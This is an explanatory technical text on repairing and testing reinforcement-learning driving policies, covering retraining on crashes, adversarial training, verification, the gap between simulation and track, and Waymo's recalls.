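A real car can steer and accelerate by any amount within its limits, unlike the car in Racetrack. Scherer (2025), in *Lifting the RARE Algorithm to Continuous State and Action Spaces*, tested RARE on two simulated robots with continuous controls. One was a simple point robot with separate controls for moving and turning, and the other was a car with two independently driven front wheels, which is harder to steer. Scherer added RARE to two standard algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO limits how far the policy can change in one update.

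In the main task, the robot earns reward for driving fast around a circle, close to its edge, while avoiding walls. The middle difficulty level has two walls and the hardest has four. Any safety violation ends the run. Scherer trained each combination with five random seeds and measured the survival probability, which is the chance of finishing without a violation.

For the car, RARE usually helped. With SAC, adding either version of RARE raised the average survival probability at both levels with walls. With PPO at the middle level, RARE slightly lowered the average, but results varied much less between seeds (the standard deviation fell from 0.22 to 0.06). At the hardest level, RARE also raised the average.

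For the point robot, RARE improved safety at the middle level but reduced it at the hardest, where SAC without RARE survived essentially every run and both versions of RARE did considerably worse. PPO also did better without RARE. After Scherer added a penalty for crashing, the results for the car became mixed, and RARE still did not clearly improve results for the point robot.

A second task, reaching a series of goals among obstacles, also gave mixed results. Scherer had time to run only one seed per combination and allowed an error of 0.1 when measuring survival probability, so the small differences between methods on this task are weak evidence either way.

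Some of the failures may come from how Scherer adapted and tested RARE. The evaluation stages scored states by return, so the robot could end up practising where it was slow instead of where it crashed. The archive also sorted states by position alone. In the second task the obstacles moved between episodes, so the best score at a position may come from an easier layout.

Scherer also used training reward to choose which network from each run to test. With RARE, part of that reward comes from restored states, which may be easier or harder than the original start, so this choice may have missed the safest network. An extra evaluation from the original start would avoid this problem but would require more simulation.

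## Does retraining on discovered crashes help?

Evaluation stages guide what a policy practises while it is still learning. Tests often find crashes only after training has finished, and developers then usually adjust the rewards or settings and train a new network from scratch. In *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024) compare this to rewriting a program from an empty file every time a test fails. Policy repair keeps the trained network and continues its training on the failures.

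Retraining on discovered crashes is meant to teach the policy things it doesn't learn from ordinary driving. A policy that crashes once in 1,000 runs gets almost no practice in the situation that leads to the crash. Once a search has found that situation, training can restart from it thousands of times.

The danger is that the network stores all its skills in the same weights. Suppose $f(s)$ is the braking that the network chooses in state $s$, and training corrects an error $e$ in a crash state $a$. A small training step changes the weights by $\eta\, e\, \nabla f(a)$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\nabla f(a)$ lists how strongly $f(a)$ depends on each weight. In any other state $b$, the braking then changes by about

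$$\Delta f(b) \approx \eta\, e\; \nabla f(a)\cdot\nabla f(b)$$

If the product of gradients $\nabla f(a)\cdot\nabla f(b)$ is half as large as $\nabla f(a)\cdot\nabla f(a)$, a correction that adds 2 m/s² of braking at $a$ also adds about 1 m/s² at $b$. The extra braking helps if $b$ is a similar emergency, but does harm if the car at $b$ has to join a gap in fast traffic.

### From a crash to a correction

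A crash shows that the policy made a mistake, but not what it should have done instead. Tappler and colleagues obtain examples of safe behaviour by fuzzing, so they need no human expert:

1. The backtracking search described earlier finds one run that completes the task, along with the boundary states, which become the tests.
2. A genetic algorithm alters the actions of this run. It favours versions that earn a high return or visit new states, and keeps every successful run as a demonstration.
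3. The tester starts the policy at each boundary state and lets it act for a fixed number of steps, with a 1% chance of a random action at each step. The policy fails the test if it reaches an unsafe state.
4. From the demonstrations, the program picks out the steps that lie near a failed test.
5. The network trains on a mixture of these steps and its own runs. The share of demonstrations rises gradually from zero to a half, so that the training data don't change abruptly.
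6. The tester runs all the tests again and repeats the repair if any fail.

Ordinary Q-learning would only gradually learn to prefer the demonstrated actions. The retraining therefore adds a margin loss, whose standard form is

$$J_E = \max_a\big[Q(s,a) + \ell(a_E,a)\big] - Q(s,a_E)$$

$a_E$ is the demonstrated action, and $\ell$ is zero for that action and a fixed margin for all others. Suppose the demonstrated action is braking, but the network's estimate is 4 for braking and 5 for accelerating. With a margin of 1, the loss is (5 + 1) − 4 = 2. It reaches zero only when the estimate for braking exceeds the estimate for accelerating by at least 1.

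*Learning from Mistakes* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a planner for driving in traffic on corrections from the seconds before a crash. The planner is a fairly small network that scores 4,096 fixed four-second paths, and the car follows the best one. When the car collides or leaves the road in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded real traffic, the program goes back over the last four seconds and uses a set of driving rules to score up to 1,024 paths at each step. It discards any step with no feasible path, because the crash may already be unavoidable there. At the remaining steps, the best paths become training targets. The program also collects near misses and moments when the car waited but the human driver moved off, or the reverse.

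The recorded human path isn't always a good target, because the policy may have driven the car somewhere the human never was. Gong and colleagues give the human path a weight of 80% while the car is close to the human's position and zero once it is far away.

Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RefineDrive*, try to change as little as possible. They work with a four-billion-weight vision-language-action model, a network first trained on images and text that then learns to output driving plans. A program collects the model's plans that cause an at-fault collision or leave the road. For each one, it searches a bank of human paths for a similar path that would be safe in the same scene. Given the scene and its failed plan, the model then learns to output a description of the failure, followed by the corrected path. The description comes from the simulator's data, such as the time of the collision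 and the object involved. On the road, the model would output only a path.

Training on the small corrections raised the model's score on the NAVSIM benchmark from 87.7 to 88.6, while training it to copy the human driver on the same failures raised it to 88.2. The human paths scored slightly higher than the corrections, so the corrections' advantage doesn't come from being better targets. Small corrections may be easier to learn because they leave most of the plan unchanged. But Sun and colleagues give only one score for each variant, and a difference of 0.4 could be due to chance in training.

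### Repairs that cause new failures

Tappler and colleagues tested their repair on Super Mario Bros., a video game in which a character runs to the right and jumps over pits and obstacles. They trained a base policy for 15,000 episodes on each level. They then compared continuing ordinary training for another 15,000 episodes with using 5,000 for fuzzing and 5,000 for each of two repairs. They repeated both procedures five times from the same base network.

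On level 3, which is full of pits, more ordinary training improved neither the score nor safety. The first repair nearly eliminated failures in the 31 tests, but the score stayed low because the character died at a point that none of the tests covered. The team added demonstrations near that point, and the second repair raised the score while keeping test failures low.

On level 4, the first repair made the policy less safe overall. It fixed most of the base policy's failures, but the policy now failed other tests that it had passed before. The second repair trained on the old and new failures together and fixed most of them, though one test still failed in three of the five repetitions. Extra ordinary training also made the policy less safe on this level, so further training can reduce safety even without a repair.

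These results support repair over more of the same training, at least in this game. The episode counts are equal, but they exclude the hundreds of thousands of network updates on stored data that the repairs also included. The final tests started from the same boundary states that had guided the repair. Random actions vary the tests slightly, but the death on level 3 shows that tests like these can miss a lot.

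Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, saw similar problems when they fed failures back during training. Their test compares pairs of situations, one of which is easier than the other. If the policy earns less in the easier one on every repetition, that situation counts as a bug. The training program tests the policy at regular intervals, collects the bugs and starts some episodes from them, with probability

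$$p = \alpha(1-\Delta)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the average size of the change in reward from one episode to the next, as a fraction of the highest reward, and $\alpha$ is usually 0.5. If three episodes have rewards of 8, 10 and 9, the changes are 0.2 and 0.1 of the highest reward, so $\Delta$ is 0.15 and $p$ is about 43%. When rewards fluctuate more, the program starts fewer episodes from bugs so that the policy can recover its ordinary skills.

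Two of the six tasks involved simplified traffic. On a highway, the method clearly reduced the number of bugs. At an intersection the results were mixed, and in one range of rewards the method's policies had more bugs than ordinarily trained ones. Among the other four tasks, the method clearly helped on one, helped slightly on two and had mixed results on one. It also produced somewhat fewer policies with high rewards.

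Eniser and colleagues suspect two causes for the weaker results. When training is unstable, a policy that practises on bugs can quickly forget how to drive from ordinary starts, and then alternate between handling the bugs and handling ordinary starts. The policy can also overfit when there are few bugs, learning those particular situations instead of the general skill. The bug counts can't rule out overfitting on the other tasks, because the test situations came from the same pool as the extra training starts.

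Replay is the usual remedy for forgetting. Gong and colleagues keep up to 4,096 earlier corrections and train on them alongside the new ones. In each round, they minimise

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + L_{\text{old}} + 0.25\,L_{\text{scores}} + 0.25\,L_{\text{human}}$$

The first two terms cover the new and the saved corrections. $L_{\text{scores}}$ keeps the planner's scores for the saved situations close to those of an earlier version, including its low scores for bad paths. $L_{\text{human}}$ adds ordinary human driving. The table shows the planner's score out of 100 on 272 difficult nuPlan scenarios, which combines safety, comfort and progress:

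| Training data in each round | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New corrections only | 60.7 | 71.3 | 75.4 | 76.1 | 79.5 | 76.2 |
| With replay and human driving | 60.7 | 71.6 | 78.6 | 80.7 | 83.0 | 83.5 |

Without replay, the planner lost more than three points in the last round. Leaving out only the human driving reduced the final score to 82.6, so most of the protection came from the saved corrections.

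Retraining also had a side effect that the total does not show. In the first round, the planner's collision score rose from 75.6 to 91.4, but its progress score fell from 94.8 to 74.7. The planner had become safer partly by making less progress. Later rounds restored most of the lost progress, and the collision score ended at 93.2.

### The same scenarios or new ones

After five rounds, Gong and colleagues' planner scored 83.5, close to the 86.0 that the recorded human drives achieve. But they retrained the planner on the same 272 scenarios they used to score it. They did the same on two other nuPlan test sets, where scores also rose, by 16 and 22 points.

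To check for memorisation, the team trained the original planner on the human drives from the 272 scenarios, and its score rose by only 0.1. Seeing the human solutions therefore isn't enough, but the planner could still have memorised the corrections, which fit its own mistakes much better. A second check, in which the other cars reacted to the planner, is more convincing. During retraining, those cars had followed their recorded paths whatever the planner did. When they reacted, the retrained planner scored 78.4, compared with 65.3 before retraining. The corrections therefore don't depend entirely on the other cars' exact movements, although the roads and starting positions were the same. The team had three test sets and could have retrained on one and scored on another, as a simple test of whether the planner had learned anything general.

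Sun and colleagues did separate the two. They collected failures only in NAVSIM's training scenes and tested the model on scenes reserved for evaluation. After the corrections, they added a stage of reinforcement learning in which the model outputs several plans for a scene and learns from their relative rewards. The reward for a plan is

$$R = 2F + (1-0.5F)\,S + 0.25\,F P$$

Here $F$ is 1 if the plan is safe and 0 otherwise, $S$ grades the safety margin from 0 to 1, and $P$ measures progress from 0 to 1. An unsafe plan earns at most 1 and a safe one at least 2, so no amount of progress can make up for a collision. These are the results on the new scenes, where higher is better:

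| Training | No at-fault collision | Stays on road | Time to collision | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.6 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 81.1 | 87.7 |
| Corrections | 98.7 | 96.4 | 95.9 | 82.0 | 88.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 97.8 | 97.7 | 94.1 | 88.8 | 91.2 |
| Corrections, then reinforcement learning | 98.7 | 98.2 | 95.9 | 87.2 | 91.7 |

Reinforcement learning accounts for most of the overall rise, but on its own it made the model more aggressive, and the collision and time-to-collision scores both fell. When training on the corrections came first, neither score fell, but the model made somewhat less progress. The corrections seem to have preserved a skill that reinforcement learning would otherwise have damaged.

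The fully retrained model stays on the road more often and makes more progress than the original, but its collision score is only 0.1 points higher, a small gain for a method that trains on the model's own collisions. The comparison also lacks a model trained for equally long on randomly chosen scenes, which would show how much of the improvement came from training on failures.

NAVSIM is an open-loop test, so these results are weak evidence of how the model would drive in closed loop, where Gao and colleagues saw other models do much worse.

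### Choosing which failures to train on

*Verifine* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) includes the comparison with randomly chosen scenes. The study uses Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA driving model that outputs a written explanation along with its path. A second model acts as a judge and answers five yes-or-no questions about each output. Two are about whether the action follows the driving instruction and whether it is safe. The other three are about whether the explanation refers to things that are visible, covers everything relevant and links these things correctly to the action. The action counts for 60% of the score and the explanation for 40%.

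A program looks for recurring failures in the judge's answers and uses them to choose 25,000 training scenes from a pool of 400,000. The driving model then trains on these scenes through reinforcement learning, with the judge's score as its reward. When progress stalls, human experts review cases where they disagree with the judge, and the team revises the judge's instructions.

Each of the three rounds starts again from the original model, with the same number of scenes and training steps. What carries over from one round to the next is the judge and the choice of scenes, so the model can't accumulate damage from repeated repairs. The team tested on 2,772 separate scenes, using a fixed second judge that compares each explanation with a human-checked one:

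| Training | Random scenes | Scenes chosen from failures |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.6 | 60.6 |
| Round 1 | 58.7 | 67.3 |
| Round 2 | 65.3 | 70.6 |
| Round 3 | 68.5 | 71.6 |

Training on failures helped more than training on random scenes, by 8.6 points in the first round and 3.1 in the third. Within each round, both versions trained with the same judge and budget, so the difference comes from the choice of scenes. By the third round, random scenes alone produced almost three quarters of the total gain, because training with the judge had become more effective. Comparing only with the original model would therefore have overstated the effect of training on failures.

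The scores measure explanations more than driving. The training judge gives an unsafe action 0.7 out of 1 if it follows the instruction and its explanation is perfect. The explanation score rose by 18% over three rounds, while the average distance between the model's path and the human's fell by only 1%, from 2.14 to 2.12 metres. Zhou and colleagues don't report crashes. The fixed judge also learned from ratings based on similar criteria, so part of the gain could come from the model learning what such judges reward.

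A judge can also become unreliable as the policy improves. The first judge's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with human ratings on mostly ordinary scenes, but only 0.07 on the difficult scenes that remained after the first round. Revising the judge raised the correlation to 0.74. Without the revision, the scores would have been almost useless for choosing the hardest training scenes.

### Retraining against reachable sets

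The repairs so far train on individual situations, so they can miss a failure that starts a few centimetres away. Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021), in *Failing with Grace*, retrain against whole sets of states. Their network steers a robot of any polygonal shape among fixed obstacles and first learns from examples of safe runs. A program then divides the robot's possible states into cells. For each cell $c$ it computes a set $\bar R_c$ that contains every state the robot could reach in the next step, and measures how much of this set overlaps the unsafe states $U$. In outline, retraining minimises

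$$J(w) = \lambda_1 \sum_{(z,u)} \big(u-\phi(z;w)\big)^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_c \text{vol}\big(\bar R_c(w)\cap U\big)$$

The first term keeps the network's action $\phi(z;w)$ close to the example action $u$ in each state $z$, and the second penalises the unsafe overlap. After each round, the program splits cells where it needs more precision and merges others to save time.

If the overlap falls to zero in every cell, no safe state leads to an unsafe one, so a robot that starts in a safe state stays safe forever in the model. If some overlap remains, it shows where the robot might enter unsafe states and puts an upper limit on how far it could go into them in one step. Vlantis and colleagues call this failing with grace. Some or all of the remaining overlap may be a false alarm, and it isn't a crash probability.

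A shrinking overlap does not always mean a safer policy either. In the corridor example, suppose that offsets of more than 1 metre are unsafe. For the policy $m=-0.5z$, the interval calculation with one box gave a range from −1.5 to 1.5 metres, which overlaps the unsafe region by 1 metre in total. With two boxes, the overlap falls to zero although the policy is the same.

Retraining with boxes that are too large can make the policy worse. For a policy $m=-kz$, the one-box range runs from $-(1+k)$ to $1+k$, so the penalty is lowest at $k=0$, when the car doesn't steer. With two boxes, the penalty is zero for any $k$ between 0 and 1. The method therefore needs to adjust the cells between rounds.

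The penalty also doesn't protect states that a proof has already covered. If the overlap shrinks by 0.3 in one cell and grows by 0.1 in a cell that had none, the total still falls. A stricter rule would accept an update only if every cell that had no overlap still has none. Because all cells share the same weights, this rule could reject most updates. A compromise is to let the overlap grow temporarily and accept only a final version that passes the full check.

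After each round of retraining the cruise controller, the verifier searched the entire input space again, so it would have listed any new unsafe region. This full check matters more than how the network was retrained. The large driving models are far beyond what such tools can verify, so their developers have to rely on tests.

### Training against an opponent

A saved crash is a recording. If the other cars follow the same paths every time, the policy can pass by learning to avoid those paths. Closed-loop adversarial training uses an opponent instead, usually a search program that controls the traffic. It finds a crash, the policy trains on it, and the opponent then searches for a crash of the updated policy. The aim is a policy $\pi$ that does well in the worst case:

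$$\max_\pi\; \min_{q\in\mathcal Q}\; \mathbb E_{x\sim q}\big[G(\pi,x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the behaviour of the other road users, $q$ is how the opponent chooses it, and $G$ is the policy's return. The set $\mathcal Q$ contains the behaviour that the tester accepts as realistic.

The earlier braking example shows why the search has to continue after retraining. The car waited one second before braking at 5 m/s², and the search found a crash at 18.5 m/s with a gap of 51 metres. If retraining halves the delay, the car stops from that speed in 43.5 metres and passes the saved test. But at 20 m/s it needs 50 metres, so a new search could find a crash with a gap of 45 metres. That crash would be avoidable, since a car that braked at once would stop in 40 metres.

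The choice of $\mathcal Q$ largely determines what the policy learns. If the opponent is allowed to ram the car, no policy can win, and the best response may be to stay parked. If the opponent can only brake gently, the policy learns little. One way to set the limit is to penalise improbable behaviour, as adaptive stress testing does.

The opponent can also change its tactics faster than the policy learns. After the policy learns to handle hard braking, the opponent may switch to cutting in, and the policy may forget how to handle braking while it practises for that. Keeping some of the earlier opponents in the training and the tests guards against this.

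Prebet and colleagues trained their second highway network with a milder version of this, in which the front car made emergency stops at random. The verifier still found thousands of unsafe regions. An opponent that adapted to the policy might have found more of them during training, but it could still miss some, as any search can.

### Choosing among verified policies

Developers can also avoid repairing a network by training many and keeping one that passes a safety check. Networks that differ only in their random seeds often have similar success rates but behave differently in rare situations. For a small robot that can move forward or turn on the spot, a verifier can check whether a network ever drives into an obstacle while one side is free, or alternates between left and right turns forever. Because developers don't change the chosen network after the check, it can't lose behaviour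 it has already learned.

If a share $q$ of networks passes, the chance that at least one of $n$ passes is $1-(1-q)^n$. With a pass rate of 5%, a team needs 59 networks for a 95% chance of success. Checking that many is quick for a small robot whose checks take seconds. For the model racing cars, a single proof took up to 19 days of processor time, and 59 proofs of that length would take about three years.

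An advantage of selecting a policy by proof rather than by testing is that a correct proof doesn't depend on lucky test runs. Suppose 100 policies all crash in 5% of runs, and a team tests each one 100 times. There is a 98% chance that the best policy will crash at most once and so look at least five times as safe as it is. The same problem affects Gong and colleagues' highest score, 86.5, which is the best of ten rounds on the scenarios used for scoring.

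Selection can't help if every network has the same fault. If Prebet and colleagues had trained 100 networks in a simulator whose drivers rarely brake hard, probably none would have learned to deal with hard braking. A proof also covers only the property that the team thought to check. Selection therefore works best when some of the candidates are already good, while repair can add a skill that all of them lack.

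### How to show that a repair worked

Retesting a policy only from positions where it crashed before can make useless retraining look effective. Suppose a car's acceleration sometimes fails, so it crashes in 10% of runs from every starting position. A tester runs it once from each of 1,000 positions and saves the roughly 100 that end in a crash. If the tester reruns these without any retraining, only about 10 will crash again, which looks like a 90% improvement. Testers therefore have to rerun the original policy from the saved positions too, and compare its crash rate with the retrained policy's.

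A repaired policy also needs two kinds of fresh tests. Random runs show whether the crash rate has fallen, and a new search with as much computing time as the first shows whether crashes have become harder to find. The developers shouldn't use the results of either test to decide when to stop retraining, because that test would then no longer be fresh.

Old tests are still useful for finding skills the policy has lost, provided they include situations it used to handle well. Suppose the number of crashes in 1,000 fixed situations falls from 60 to 40. The repair may have fixed 20 crashes and caused none, or fixed 45 and caused 25. In the second case the improvement is probably real, since a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time if the repair had made no overall difference. But an engineer would want to check the 25 new crashes before releasing the policy, especially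 if they involve pedestrians and the ones it fixed involved kerbs.

The retrained policy should be compared with a copy that got the same amount of extra training without the failures. The training budget should also include the simulator time used for fuzzing, searching and measuring. Zhou and colleagues come closest to this design, with separate test scenes and equal training, but they measure explanations instead of crashes. Tappler and colleagues measure safety directly and give both methods the same number of episodes, but they have no fresh tests. All five of their repetitions start from the same base network, so they don't show how often the repair would work on a different one.

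## Do results from a model hold on the road?

Nearly every result so far comes from a model of a car and its surroundings, and engineers disagree about how well these results hold on a real road. The stricter view is that a proof or a crash found in a model is evidence about real driving only to the extent that the model is accurate. Raquel Urtasun, who runs the self-driving company Waabi, takes a similar position in Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026). She wants developers to prove that a simulator is realistic before regulators rely on simulated driving tests.

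Other engineers expect a model's probabilities to be wrong but its ranking of situations to be correct. Suppose a policy crashes in 30% of simulated runs at one bend and 2% at another. The true rates on the road may be 10% and 1%, but an engineer who trusts the simulation would still start with the more dangerous bend. Anyone who uses simulation to choose a few cases for a test track relies on this weaker claim.

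### A small error in braking strength

Suppose a car brakes at $b$ from speed $v$ towards a stationary vehicle $d$ metres ahead. It needs $v^2/(2b)$ metres to stop. If that is more than $d$, it hits the vehicle at

$$v_{\text{hit}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2bd}$$

The table applies this to two situations. The model assumes braking at 8 m/s², and the other rows show what happens if the real brakes are weaker.

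| Real braking | A: 20 m/s, gap of 27 m | B: 10 m/s, gap of 7 m |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | stops 2.0 m short | stops 0.75 m short |
| 7.5 m/s² | stops 0.3 m short | stops 0.3 m short |
| 7 m/s² | hits at 4.7 m/s | hits at 1.4 m/s |
| 6 m/s² | hits at 8.7 m/s | hits at 4.0 m/s |

In situation A, brakes about 7% weaker than the model assumes would turn a safe stop into a crash, and a wet road can easily reduce braking by more than that. The ranking can also change: B is closer to a crash in the model, but A is worse when braking is below 7.5 m/s², because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. A ranking still holds if the error affects both situations alike. For example, of two cars at the same speed, the one with the smaller gap is in more danger however strong the brakes are.

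A proof can allow for this error by covering every braking strength between 6 and 8 m/s². The car would then have to be more cautious, needing a gap of more than 33 m at 20 m/s instead of 25 m. This method also works only for errors that somebody has thought of and can put limits on.

### Rerunning simulated cases on a track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compares simulated and real runs of the same test cases. The car ran Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving program that uses neural networks to detect obstacles and passes the detections to separate prediction and planning software. The team built a detailed simulation of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California.

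In the scenario, the car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and then walks on. Three settings varied: when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other.

About 2% of 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. The team plotted the safety margin against the settings and picked seven cases to test on the track. Two had failed in simulation, three had passed but were close to failures, and two had passed and were surrounded by other passes. The team left out another group of failures, in which the pedestrian set off late, because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them.

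On the track, a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for around 25 runs, so nobody could have tried all 1,294 cases this way. These are the results:

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe, close to failures | 3 | 10 | 1 |
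| Safe, far from failures | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Cases that failed in simulation also failed in 62.5% of their track runs, and cases that passed in simulation also passed in 93.3% of theirs. If simulated and track results were unrelated, agreement at least this strong would occur less than 1% of the time. That calculation assumes the runs are independent, but repeated runs of the same case are not. The samples are also small, so the 95% confidence intervals for the true recurrence rates are wide, from 24% to 91% for the failures and from 68% to almost 100% for the passes.

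The simulator was good at picking cases, but the distances it predicted were unreliable. In one case that passed in simulation with 5.85 m between car and pedestrian, a track run came within 1.94 m. In another, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m over five track runs.

A simulator that is right about most passes can still miss most failures. Suppose the track rates held for all the simulated cases. The 2% that failed in simulation would fail on the track 62.5% of the time, which is 1.25% of all cases. The 98% that passed would fail 6.7% of the time, which is 6.5% of all cases. Five out of six real failures would then come from cases that the simulator had passed. The true share is probably lower, because the team deliberately chose passes close to failures. But a team that tests only simulated failures on the track can't find out how many real failures the simulator missed.

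### Sources of the gap

Fremont and colleagues measured the gap between simulation and track by simulating four track runs five times each, using the settings that had actually occurred on the track. They compared the paths using the Skorokhod distance, which is roughly the largest deviation between two paths in position or timing, in metres or seconds. The real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11 on average. If this distance has a known upper limit, any property that holds in simulation by a larger margin also holds on the track. The largest simulated margin in the seven cases was 3.45 m, so none of the simulated results was guaranteed to hold on the track.

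Some of the gap came from the vehicle's motion. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope accurately. Differences in sensing are harder to correct. The simulated LiDAR returned fewer points than the real one, and the team could not say how much small rendering details affected how well the car detected obstacles. A similar sensing problem made the F1/10 cars crash when shiny walls kept their LiDAR rays from returning to the sensor.

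Other road users add an error that track tests cannot remove. Even on a track, the team had to start the pedestrian dummy on its platform by hand when a timer ran out. On a public road, nobody knows how often drivers brake or pedestrians hesitate, and a simulator may never produce the dangerous behaviour. Drivers in the highway simulator, for example, rarely braked hard.

The written safety property can also be wrong. In the run that hit the dummy, the smallest distance between the centres of the car and the dummy was 2.06 m. Another run came within 1.58 m without a collision. The car's front bumper is 2.1 m from its centre but its side is only 0.95 m away, so the same distance can mean a collision in front and a miss at the side. A search that minimised this distance would have ranked the miss as more dangerous than the collision.

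Even when a simulated failure recurs on the track, it may have a different cause. One of the two cases that failed in simulation was unsafe in two of its four track runs. In one run, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second and the car hit it. In the other, Apollo detected the dummy but kept switching between yielding and overtaking. Retraining on the simulated version might fix only one of these faults.

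### Tests that change result from run to run

A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when nothing has changed. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), between 1% and 5% of simulated driving tests were flaky, depending on the definition of a failure. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) cites work by Osikowicz and colleagues that found significant nondeterminism in several commonly used simulators. It lists physics calculations, image rendering and programs running in parallel as possible causes.

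Even a 1% share of flaky tests matters when real failures are rare. Suppose a policy truly fails in 10 of 10,000 tests, and another 100 tests are flaky and fail half the time. The tester then sees about 60 failures, and about 50 of them are flaky. Rerunning each failure five times and keeping only those that fail every time would leave about two of the 50.

This filter can discard real failures, because they can be intermittent too. It would probably have discarded the track case in which the car hit the dummy, since that case was unsafe only half the time. The five simulations of each track run also differed. The simulator was deterministic, so the variation came from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator. If it came from Apollo, the real car has it too. Instead of discarding an intermittent test, it is safer to record how often it fails and find out whether the randomness comes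 from the simulator or from software that will run in the car.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes another filter, which runs tests in two simulators and prioritises tests with the same outcome in both. This should remove faults specific to one simulator, but it works badly if most failures occur in only one of the two.

### Mixing cheap and accurate simulators

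Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) found this in *SimFusion* when they compared simple simulators with accurate ones. The simple ones give the driving software the exact positions of obstacles and use basic equations of motion. The accurate ones have detailed physics, and one also simulates LiDAR. The team tested two driving programs, Autoware Mini and the path planner FrenetiX. Both are modular systems that run on research vehicles, so the results may differ for a single large network.

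Across 592 scenarios, the low-compute simulator and the accurate one gave the same outcome 78.5% of the time for Autoware Mini and 62.3% of the time for FrenetiX. Nearly all of these matching outcomes were passes. Only 1.7% of scenarios ended in failure in both simulators.

The published error rates are also evidence against the idea that the two simulators rank scenarios by danger in the same order. For one of the two programs, 18% of the scenarios that passed in the less accurate simulator failed in the more accurate one, compared with 6.5% of those that failed in the less accurate one. An engineer who used the less accurate simulator to pick the most dangerous scenarios would have done better choosing at random. The paper's text and its rates conflict over whether missed failures or false alarms were more common, but the conclusion is the same either way.

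SimFusion makes use of the cheap simulator by predicting where it can be trusted. A classifier learns from the 592 paired results to estimate the chance that the two simulators will agree on a scenario. During a search, the program runs a scenario in the cheap simulator if this chance is above 0.8 and in the accurate one otherwise. The table gives the average number of failures per search that the accurate simulator confirmed, with equal search time for each method:

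| Test problem | Cheap only | Accurate only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Car cutting in | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Motorway lane change | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

On average, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the accurate simulator alone, with 31% fewer runs of that simulator. These figures exclude the paired runs for training the classifier, which took 7.4 hours for Autoware Mini.

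A check by Sorokin and colleagues suggests that the classifier explains less than half of the gain, although they credit the gain to it. When they chose the simulator at random for each scenario, SimFusion's lead over random choice was only 17% for Autoware Mini and 22% for FrenetiX. On the lane change, random choice would have found about 36 failures per search. That is still more than twice as many as the accurate simulator found alone, probably because quicker runs let the search go through more rounds.

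The method also misses failures. When the team took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the less accurate simulator and reran them in the more accurate one, 20% failed on the pedestrian problem and 16% on the lane change. Finding no failures with SimFusion is therefore weak evidence of safety. The failures it does find are confirmed only in the more accurate simulator, and a simulated failure may not occur on a real track. On the GoMentum track, three of eight runs of simulated failures were safe.

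### How Waymo looks for failures

An operator with a fleet can also collect failures from the road. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three learned systems: the Driver, which controls the car, a Simulator, and a Critic, which judges the driving. In one training loop, the Driver practises in the Simulator by reinforcement learning. The other loop starts from real driving:

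1. The Critic flags poor driving in the records of driverless trips.
2. Waymo generates better behaviour for the same events and trains the Driver on it.
3. The new Driver runs in the Simulator, and the Critic checks whether the fault has gone.
4. Waymo releases the new version if its safety review finds no unreasonable risk.

This is retraining on discovered failures, on a far larger scale than in the academic studies. Its weakness is that the Driver, Simulator and Critic all come from the same underlying model. An error in how that model represents a situation may lead the Simulator to portray it wrongly and the Critic to approve the wrong response. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns that without a discerning Critic the Driver risks "grading its own homework", but sharing a model makes that harder to avoid. A separate program in the car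 also checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, much like a shield.

In February 2026, Waymo (2026) presented a simulator that generates camera and LiDAR data for events its cars have rarely or never encountered. One published example was a flooded residential street. Two months later, an empty Waymo car detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove on, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), published by the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Its interim remedy was to keep cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding, which did not change how the policy responds to water.

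The example shows that a developer who can simulate a dangerous situation may still not have tested the policy in every version of it. It doesn't show that the simulator was unrealistic, since Waymo may never have simulated a flood on a fast road. Waymo holds that there is no substitute for driverless miles on real roads, because they reveal situations that simulation misses.

### The school-bus recall

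US drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. The company explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its software is designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. While a car waited for a stopped bus, the software could treat the car as an obstruction and move it off.

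This feature existed before the fault, which began with a software release dated 20 August 2025. The release changed how the car predicts the behaviour of other road users, and that change altered a decision made in another part of the system. Repairing a network can similarly break something it used to do well.

That release reached the road with the fault, whatever tests it had passed. Waymo's monitoring of its fleet picked up the first known case on 22 September, and engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. Media reports, not Waymo's monitoring, prompted the regulator, NHTSA, to open its investigation on 17 October, according to the opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

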